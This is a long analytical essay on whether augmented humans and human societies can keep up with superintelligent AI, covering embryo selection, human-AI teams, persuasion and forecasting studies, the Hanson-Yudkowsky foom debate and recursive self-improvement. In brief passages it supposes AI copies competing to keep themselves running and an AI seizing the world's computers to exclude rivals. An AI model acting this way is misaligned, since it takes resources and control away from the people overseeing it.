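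Voss's argument fails for narrow tools. A polygenic score can help parents have more intelligent children, but it cannot improve itself. People could in principle enhance themselves a great deal with specialised programs for genetics and brain surgery, without ever building a general machine that could redesign itself. But as long as companies build general AI without waiting for this, Voss needs only the weaker claim that the AI will reach much greater intelligence before people do.

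Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make that claim with an analogy in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Somebody might in principle build a cyborg horse that could keep up with a racing car, but nobody could have done it with the technology of 1908, when Ford began selling the Model T, even with a head start of up to twenty years. Improving an evolved animal is harder than building a vehicle from parts one understands. They add that research on enhancing people could also help AI development. If neuroscientists began to work out how brains store thoughts, AI researchers might use the half-finished results before anyone had a working implant. Emulation has the same problem, since it needs even more knowledge of the brain.

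The analogy is convincing about the order of events but less so about who gets left behind, because anyone in 1908 who could buy a Model T didn't have to compete with one on horseback. The cyborg horse fairly represents someone whose rival has a machine and won't share it, or everyone, if people are competing against the machine itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect augmented humans to match a superintelligence, but they still want people to augment themselves because they think smarter people might find a way out of the danger. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New Paper* (2013) had suggested that iterated selection might be the only form of augmentation, apart from emulation, large enough to change the odds of building AI safely.

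The best reply to the cyborg horse argument starts from this hope. Augmented people have to keep up with AI only if AI keeps improving, and Yudkowsky and Soares direct their argument at "unrestrained AI progress". If governments stopped AI at its present level, a gain of 7 IQ points a generation would no longer be hopelessly slow. People would have to become capable of solving a fixed problem, such as how to make a superintelligence share human values, before the halt ended. A society in which four times as many people had an IQ above 145 would have a better chance of doing so, and a society that had mastered iterated selection might have a much better chance.

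However, MIRI was not sure that smarter people would make the world safer. They might be wiser and more careful, but they might also speed up AI more than safety, because the work of building AI is easier to split among many researchers than safety work is. An effective halt would remove much of this worry by making the dangerous work illegal, but not all of it, because smarter people would also be better at running a secret project on fewer computers.

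The required length of the halt is the harder problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that augmentation is no substitute for stopping AI research, and the timelines support this. A pause of two or three years would end before an embryo chosen today had started school. Waiting for ordinary embryo selection would require a halt until nearly 2050, and waiting for iterated selection would require one until about 2060. Every major power would have to keep to the halt through several changes of government. Implants or gene editing for adults could shorten the wait, but so far neither has made a healthy person more intelligent.

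## How far above augmented people AI could rise

Even the most successful embryo selection would leave people with biological brains. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI systems have over them.

Two of these concern speed. Models can already read several books in seconds, and more computing power lets a model think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. A model can hold far more in its working memory than a person, and today's models have memorised large parts of the internet. It can move to a better computer, perhaps without stopping, while a person keeps the same brain for life. Its owner can copy everything it has learned along with its code, which makes it possible to back it up, pause it or run thousands of copies. Identical copies can pool their experience by exchanging records of what happened or by averaging the changes that learning makes to their parameters.

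People who use AI get some of its advantages. Someone can have a model read fifty books overnight and question it about them in the morning, although she can use only as much of the answer as she understands. But using AI doesn't let people copy their own expertise. A radiologist cannot transfer twenty years of practice to a colleague, while a laboratory that has trained one AI radiologist can run as many copies of it as its computers allow.

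All six advantages grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold, spending on computing grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing a task needs to a third. Together these trends multiply useful computing by about 11 a year, which the researchers round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, so for every copy of an AI that runs today, its owner could run 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

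Spending can't grow like that forever. Even without that growth, they estimate that the computing cost of a given task would fall at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Falling costs would also help the public by making today's best AI cheap for everyone, so a laboratory would lead only by what it had built since.

Brains may keep some advantages. Analogue computing could in principle use less energy than digital computing. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep concepts because they can take in and pass on so little information, and that a machine without this bottleneck has less need to form them. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human writing seems to give models human concepts, at least to some degree.

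### A mind that is also a society

AI can be copied exactly, so the case for large numbers applies to machines too. Stiegler imagined a worldwide network absorbing one brain in a box, but the box's owner can run a million copies of that brain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a small example. An engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Fable 5.2, a model the company released in November 2026, to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with its own drivers, windows and login screen.

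A society of AI copies avoids some of the costs of a human organisation. Its owner can train one medical specialist and copy it, instead of sending ten thousand people through medical school. Copies that share a goal don't need bonuses or contracts to make them work towards it.

AIs can also communicate with little effort. A chief executive who gave each of 10,000 employees ten minutes a week would need almost 1,700 hours a week, so human companies put layers of managers between the executive and the staff, and information gets lost on the way up. About 42 copies of an AI executive could hold all those conversations in a 40-hour week and then merge their notes. Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI organisations could have fewer layers of management than human ones and make more decisions centrally.

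The weakness of a society of copies is that its members are so alike. Genewein and colleagues think human groups gain much of their intelligence from specialists who know different things, and they leave open how much a group of identical models can gain. An owner can add variety by giving copies different instructions or training them for different jobs, but a flaw from the original training may survive in all of them. If that flaw is a slightly wrong goal, none of the copies is likely to oppose it. Copies with the same goal may also come into conflict, because if each tries to keep itself running, they will compete for computers.

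People who rely on AI risk the same weakness, even if they use different models. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when two models from different laboratories failed the same business task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers. The errors came from misreading company policies, so the figure may not apply to other work. If it does, asking a rival's model is a poor way to get a second opinion.

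### A yardstick and a harder test

Since one AI can be a whole organisation, Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than such a group on virtually every kind of task, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Against 30,000 experts, it would have to outdo 300,000 years of expert work in one year.

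AI may already have come close on one problem. OpenAI's agents proved their Navier–Stokes result in 88 hours, although far fewer than 30,000 mathematicians had ever worked on the problem together. But the demand for speed suits some tasks badly. No intelligence can learn in one year whether a drug works if doctors must follow patients for five years to find out.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a definition they decided not to use, under which a system is superintelligent when it does as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. This standard is stricter, because if experts could still beat the system at some task, a joint team could leave that task to them and outperform the system alone. The researchers also worried that the definition would make people sound obsolete, even though somebody must still decide what is worth doing.

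The harder test is more useful for judging a contest with augmented people, because it compares the AI with people who have the same AI. A society with access to the best AI stays ahead of that AI on its own as long as people still add something. After that, the society is only as capable as the AI it can get.

People can be worse than a machine and still add something. Suppose an AI and a group of people both estimate a quantity, and neither is consistently too high or too low. Let a be the standard deviation of the AI's errors, h that of the people's errors, and r the correlation between the two. The best weighted average of their estimates has an error variance of

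a² × h² × (1 − r²) / (a² + h² − 2 × r × a × h)

which is always smaller than the AI's own a², unless r is exactly a/h. If the people's errors are twice as large as the AI's and the correlation is 0.2, the best mixture gives the people a weight of 14% and makes the typical error about 4% smaller. If their errors are ten times as large and the correlation is 0.05, the improvement is about a tenth of one per cent, and nobody would notice if the people went home.

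The same calculation shows how people can make an AI's estimates worse. In the example where people's errors are twice as large as the AI's, averaging the two with equal weight gives errors 20% larger than the AI's alone. So people need to know how much weight to give their own judgment, and they are often bad at this.

### People paired with machines

Kasparov played a chess match with computer help in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine could matter more than the player's strength. Chess programs later became so strong that players who overruled them usually chose a worse move. Correspondence chess still allows players to use programs, and nearly every game in its recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. This may be because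 the players no longer add anything, or because play is now so close to perfect that nobody could improve it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combining the two tended to help when people were stronger alone and hurt when the AI was. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. These AI systems are now outdated, but people working with a more accurate AI still have to decide when to overrule it.

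Medical studies from 2025 found the same difficulty with chatbots. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with ordinary reference material, but no better than GPT-4 alone. Members of the public did much worse in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, by Bean and colleagues. The models alone named a relevant illness in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. Both studies used models that are now old, and a better model might ask about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned.

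The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet it has hired 55% more radiologists since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them, according to the magazine Prospect. This is good evidence that radiologists are keeping their jobs, but it only weakly indicates whether AI diagnoses better than they do, because radiologists have other duties and the number of scans may have grown.

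Researchers who work with AI have become much faster. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cites an exercise in which Anthropic gave teams 16 hours with Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for the company's Opus 5.5. By that estimate, if a working day is eight hours, the teams worked more than seven times as fast as they could have without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

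The exercise didn't test Mythos working alone, so it doesn't show whether the people were still useful. Many studies of human-AI teams also leave out this comparison and measure only how much AI helps people, which is what an employer wants to know.

### The prediction that people with tools would keep up

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI should be compared with trained teams that have their own tools, which most discussions of superhuman AI fail to do. Their reason is that people have always used new tools to extend their abilities beyond biology. They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, but they attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other kinds of work. In many of the areas where people fear AI most, they expect chance to limit how well anyone can do, and they think skilled people are already near that limit.

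They predicted from this that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations. In most of the experiments, the persuader argued for a British policy, and the researchers measured how far the other person's agreement moved on a 100-point scale. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than random members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. None of the 275 individuals the researchers assessed was more persuasive than the AI.

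The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This only reduced the AI's advantage to 4.1 points. Canvassers and an AI also competed to raise money for Save the Children from people who could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 7 pence.

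Most of the advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write at a debater's speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted most of the difference in persuasiveness between groups, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

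These results damage Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning more than their prediction. They had expected speed to matter in few places outside games like chess, and it mattered a great deal in a conversation about public policy. Their prediction is less affected because changing one's mind about a policy, or giving a charity part of a £1 bonus, is hardly acting against one's own interests, and because every human persuader worked alone. At a debater's pace, 294 words take more than eight minutes to write. In that time, a team of five with a file of prepared facts could send much more, and might catch up. A team that used a persuasive AI would probably catch up completely, but its members might then be doing little more than passing on the AI's replies.

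Forecasting suits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better, because chance really does limit everyone. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance of p and someone gives it a probability of q, the expected score is

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

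If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% gets an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better, and one who says 70% gets 0.17, so a perfect forecast improves the score very little. But the best possible score depends on what the forecaster knows. If a document that nobody else has read raises the chance to 95%, a forecaster who has read it can average about 0.05. An AI that reads everything might therefore beat people who make perfect use of what they know.

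In October 2025, a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) still outperformed AI on ForecastBench, a running comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute. Their median forecast had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). The institute extrapolated that AI would draw level around November 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats their predictions about both forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. But a tie wouldn't refute the forecasting prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor said only that AI would not be meaningfully better.

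The superforecasters' median benefits from combining many forecasts, so it represents a team better than any single debater does. But most of those forecasts predate today's AI tools. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues found that ordinary forecasters were 24% to 28% more accurate with a good AI assistant than with a weaker one. Better AI can therefore also raise the scores of the people it competes against, at least until they do best by copying its answer.

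### Where more intelligence stops helping

Other tasks have ceilings as well, and a superintelligence can't gain much on people who are already near one. A child who knows the right moves in noughts and crosses can hold any opponent to a draw. Anyone with a copy of the solution to draughts, which Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues published in 2007, can do the same in that game. They needed 18 years to solve it, but other people can use the solution at once.

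In chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny errors in measurement grow until they ruin the forecast. If the error doubles every d days,

useful days of forecast = d × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error)

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Real weather is even harder to forecast, because very small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Genewein and colleagues expect living things, economies and societies to be similarly hard to predict, because nobody can simulate them accurately enough and an AI would have to wait to see what happens. That would limit an AI's plans for controlling a society as well as its forecasts.

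Some problems are hard because there are too many possibilities to check. If each extra item doubles the time needed to find the best answer, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items. This limit applies to the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate answers are often good enough in practice.

Some of these limits also rest on conjectures that may be wrong. The exponential time hypothesis holds, roughly, that the time to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size, and Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. If the time grew more slowly, faster computers could solve much larger puzzles. Suppose it doubled only when the square root of the number of items rose by one, rather than with each added item. A computer a million times as fast could then go from 100 items to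 900 in the same time, instead of to 120.

Slow experiments also limit how fast research can go. An AI can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but the cells used to test them still take time to grow.

Genewein and colleagues discuss one more possible ceiling, which co-author Alexander Lerchner calls the abstraction barrier. Models learn mostly from what people have written, so they may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. A modern model trained only on texts from before Newton probably wouldn't work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

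That thought experiment is a weaker objection than it looks, because no single person in 1600 could have worked out general relativity either. Physicists needed three centuries of new mathematics, instruments and observations. A fairer test would give a large society of AI agents a laboratory and time to build on one another's work. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a society might far exceed human ability even if none of its members did.

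Genewein and colleagues stress that the known limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. A limit protects people only where they can get close to it themselves, as they can in draughts. It doesn't protect them if the AI can get halfway there and they can get only a tenth of the way.

### An uneven gap

AI has already passed people at some kinds of work and is well behind them at others. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert in the right speciality could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but probably no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, for about $2.30 each. The researchers initially marked several of its answers wrong, but found that the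 mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

Astra solved every problem that any of the other four AI models solved, so a relay of all five would have scored no higher than Astra alone. Hong and Page's argument for diverse groups requires that someone can make progress where the best solver stops, and none of the other four models could. But Astra left only one problem unsolved, so the others had little room to help.

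Someone had already chosen these calculations and stated them clearly. Chandra and colleagues report that agents have poor taste in problems and are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the original proves too hard. They describe this as an impression rather than a measurement. They also wrote that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A month later, according to Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the field. That is strong evidence that it can solve problems, but other people had already decided that these two were worth solving.

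Results are weaker on work that has no single right answer. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when Epoch graded them by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

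In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee either, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though they were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings.

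The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is the hotel-review mistake in reverse. If such a model led a team, it would reject some of what the human members could add, and the team might do no better than the model alone.

There is a similar gap in paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test in which human judges compare AI work with a professional's on projects in architecture, animation, data analysis and other fields. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than 5.2, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test began.

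The gap between AI and people doesn't follow what people find difficult. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, calls it "Jagged AGI" because it is close to human experts overall but well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

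For now, this leaves people with useful work even beside the strongest models. A physicist can choose the question and let Astra do the calculation, and an editor can notice that a correct report has missed the main finding. But an AI's average performance can hide how much a few weak points matter. If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and an AI does nine perfectly but gets the last right only half the time, it completes the job half the time. Having a person do the last step could nearly double the number of jobs completed. Improving the AI at that step would have the same effect, and the person would no longer be needed.

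## Whether a self-improving leader can outpace a society that shares its improvements

Developers keep improving AI and now use AI to help, so next year's model may easily do a task that today's AI gets wrong. Everyone else improves too, partly by using what the developers sell. Whether the leading developer can outpace them depends on how much each improvement helps it make the next one, and on how soon other people get those improvements.

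### Two views of growth

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky began on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI later collected it in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools each useful for improving the others and plans to use them to improve one another in private. It sells a few minor patents but keeps the best tools for its own toolmakers, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly, and that only three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy much.

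His case against UberTool, and against an AI that tries the same thing, has three premises:

- A useful ability rests on thousands of small insights more than on a few big ones.
- Those insights come from a large community of builders and users, so no project makes most of them.
- Trade and copying carry the insights to everyone else.

If all three are true, the whole community grows together, and a secretive project has only its own small contribution to hold back.

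Yudkowsky accepted most of this for ordinary tools, but objected that tools don't change the toolmaker's mind. People have used each generation of tools to invent the next, but always with brains much like those of 10,000 years ago. An AI that rewrote its own thinking would improve the mind that does the inventing. It could also take over more and more of the intellectual work that UberTool would have to get from outsiders. Hanson's second premise would then fail, and so might the third, because discoveries made inside one company's computers could stay there.

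Hanson asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. Many inventions have let people improve things they could not before, yet the growth rate has rarely changed. Yudkowsky answered with the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If its makers run it on its own code, it might become 50% faster. But it would then find the same improvements, only sooner, so running it on itself again would achieve nothing.

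He compared real recursion to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each gain in ability leads to a further gain k times as large. An initial gain g then adds up to

total gain = g + g × k + g × k² + … = g / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. A 10% gain eventually becomes 20% if k is 0.5, and 100% if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the gains never die away. Hanson's premises imply that k is small for any single project, because most of what the project needs comes from elsewhere. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to push k above 1. Neither of them could measure it in 2008.

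### Engelbart's plan

Hanson had a real example of UberTool in mind, the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. He meant "a way of life in an integrated domain", not a collection of clever tricks (quoted in Nielsen 2015). He planned for his team to build tools that helped it build better tools, a process he called bootstrapping. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, videoconferencing, email and linked documents like those on today's web. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

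Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. Hanson chose him because he had about as good a start as anyone could hope for. He understood the most powerful invention of the century long before others did, and he had skilled colleagues who worked on his plan for years. But their tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have made much difference, because the team would still have lacked the thousands of small insights that make such software work well.

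Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools helped with the wrong part of the job. If Engelbart expected to make writers 20% more productive by freeing them from the typewriter, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into fighting it, the real gain would be 2%. The hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain, and Engelbart had no way to edit the brain. His team also produced very little of the technology it used. If a group makes 1% of the progress it depends on and becomes 50% more productive, total progress speeds up by only 0.5%.

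So the two men agree about Engelbart more than they seem to, since both think the rest of the world did nearly all the work. Engelbart's failure can't show what would happen if a project could also produce its own workers. It is also a single case, and because his team ran out of money early, it is poor evidence of how far bootstrapping can go.

A reader of the blog objected that Engelbart's idea had succeeded, but for everybody. Engineers need current computers to design new chips, and people all over the world contribute to both. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity is already growing explosively compared with the rest of nature, but he worried about a machine that would grow that fast compared with humanity.

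### What a million researchers are worth

Economists often describe research with an equation associated with the growth theorist Charles Jones:

rate of progress = c × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets the parallelisation penalty. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate work and wait for one another's results. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if researchers use up the easy discoveries first.

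With λ at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, and a million researchers make progress only 1,000 times as fast as one. One equally able mind that thought 1,000 times as fast would match them all, since it would never duplicate its own work. With λ at 0.75, the mind would have to think about 31,600 times as fast. This modest change in λ raises the required speed about thirtyfold, and nobody has measured λ across a range as wide as one researcher to a million.

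Slow experiments hold back the fast mind much more than the crowd. Suppose researchers spend part of their time waiting for results that nobody can hurry. By Amdahl's law, a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast then gains much less than a factor of 1,000:

| Share of a researcher's time spent waiting | Speed-up of the fast mind | Researchers who match it if λ = 0.5 | Researchers who match it if λ = 0.75 |
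|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 91 | 8,300 | 410 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 98 | 21 |

The society also has to wait for experiments to finish, but it can run thousands at once. The fast mind could and should run many at once too, but it would need enough laboratories for all of them. It would also lose some of its advantage, because it couldn't use the results of one experiment to design another that runs at the same time.

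In AI research, most experiments are trial runs on computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If a company used AI to multiply its research labour by 1,000 but had no more computing for experiments, its progress would be about 45 times as fast. That may be an overestimate, because the formula behind it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing. At some point, researchers would be unable to make further progress without more computing to run their tests.

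The rest of the world also has plenty of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Suppose a leader has one eighth of the world's computing and everyone else has the rest. By Greenblatt's formula, the leader would need almost five times as much research labour as all the others combined to progress as fast. The real requirement is lower, because the others use most of their computers for things other than AI research and don't pool their results. A company that can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a private model might well meet it.

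A leader that keeps its discoveries secret knows more than the society, because it can also read everything the society publishes. The leader loses this advantage if everybody else stops publishing too.

Recursion enters the equation when AI does the research, because R then grows with A. If research labour rises in proportion to A,

rate of progress = c × A^(λ + φ)

and the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising whenever λ + φ is greater than 1. Computer chips give some idea of the numbers. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that it took 18 times as much research effort to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s. That number had meanwhile risen about a millionfold. With λ at 0.5, these figures imply that φ is about 0.9, so the sum is 1.4. If better chips had automatically supplied researchers in proportion, progress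 would have accelerated instead of holding steady.

That result is better for Yudkowsky's case than one might expect from a study famous for finding that ideas get harder to find. But chip makers needed factories costing billions of dollars as well as more thinking, and AI algorithms may not improve along the same curve as chips.

### Recursion inside one company

A 2026 study gives some direct evidence of how much AI speeds up its own development. Staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about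 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic's employees reported a much bigger effect. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff in informal polls estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, though METR treated this as very weak evidence. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that an engineering speed-up of 1.6 times makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. As in Yudkowsky's typewriter argument, the gain shrinks because engineering is only part of the labour, work on algorithms also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only part of AI progress.

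Tadepalli disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments. He calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the contribution of this extra computing is counted separately. METR was confident that faster growth in training runs was not the cause, but computing for experiments is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, a leader can't accelerate much through software alone and must keep buying chips from companies that also sell to its rivals.

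In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. The acceleration became clear once METR added models that Anthropic had not released. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the rest of society will notice a leader pulling away and respond in time.

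But a doubled rate of progress doesn't show that k has passed 1, because a speed-up can happen just once, as with the compiler that becomes 50% faster. Mowshowitz's argument requires each speed-up to help cause another, and one year of data from one company can't establish that. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months but had no confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

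METR also found that Anthropic's staff use AI mainly as an assistant. So the company is still closer to Engelbart's plan than to a mind that rewrites itself, though it has much better tools and does far more of the relevant work in-house. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

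### How quickly others catch up

Spillover can keep a society close to a faster leader. Suppose the society makes some progress of its own and also copies the leader, and the further behind it is, the more there is to copy. The lead then settles at

lead = (leader's growth − society's own growth) / copying rate

where lead and growth are both in factors of ten, and a copying rate of 1 means that the society copies fast enough to close the present gap in a year if the leader stood still and the pace of copying held.

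For example, suppose the leader improves tenfold a year, or one factor of ten, and the society improves about threefold on its own, or half a factor of ten. With a copying rate of 1, the lead settles at half a factor of ten, which makes the leader about three times as capable as the society. If secrecy cuts the copying rate to 0.25, the lead grows to two factors of ten, or 100 times. If the copying rate stays at 1 but the leader improves a hundredfold a year, the lead settles at about 32 times. If the leader's growth rate keeps rising, the lead keeps growing too.

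Hanson listed many factors that widen or narrow one competitor's lead. Competitors stay close if information leaks, if they share standards, or if they supply one another, since a winner's gains also reach its suppliers. The gaps grow when resources are unequal or when a few crucial design choices matter more than many small ones. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations because information had come to leak much more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added that some resources are exclusive, unlike a good design, which any number of people can use. For example, an AI that seized the world's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs from using them.

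AI development has depended on big choices more than Hanson's first premise suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* singles out the Transformer, the network design that replaced older ones for language in 2017 and 2018. The Transformer's advantage grows as models get larger. In 2022, a correction known as Chinchilla changed how developers balance a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. But even large insights can spread to everyone. Researchers at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind published both ideas, and the whole industry used them. OpenAI then turned the Transformer into the first hugely popular chatbot.

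China's AI companies are a good test of how much leaders' improvements spread when the leaders try to prevent it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch's estimate that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, so the figure is also a rough guide to how far publicly available models trail. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the gap, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

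The same article reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much the Chinese companies gain from copying. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one, cuts that lead by about six and a half months. Companies that are behind also read research posts, hire people who know the methods, and buy the leaders' old training data at a fraction of the original price.

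Others can copy a leader's advance very quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and hid most of the model's reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good at mathematics, and published the model's parameters and a paper on how it had trained them. So four months after OpenAI previewed this major advance, anyone with enough computers could build on it.

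However, followers who only copy the leader never get past it, and they can copy only what it sells. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the true gap might not shrink at all. The rest of society would face the same limit. An UberTool that sold nothing would be much harder to copy than a company with millions of customers, but it would forgo their money. AI companies need enormous amounts of money to buy computers, which is one of the better reasons to expect them to keep selling.

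Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless become more secretive. They now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillers, customers who collect answers in bulk to train their own models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90% to 99% cut in the data distillers obtain, and OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But a coding model has to show customers its file edits and commands, and a follower can train on those without seeing the reasoning. Anthropic attributed one campaign of 151 million exchanges, aimed largely at software engineering, to the Chinese company Alibaba. Software skill is also what a company most needs to speed up its own AI research.

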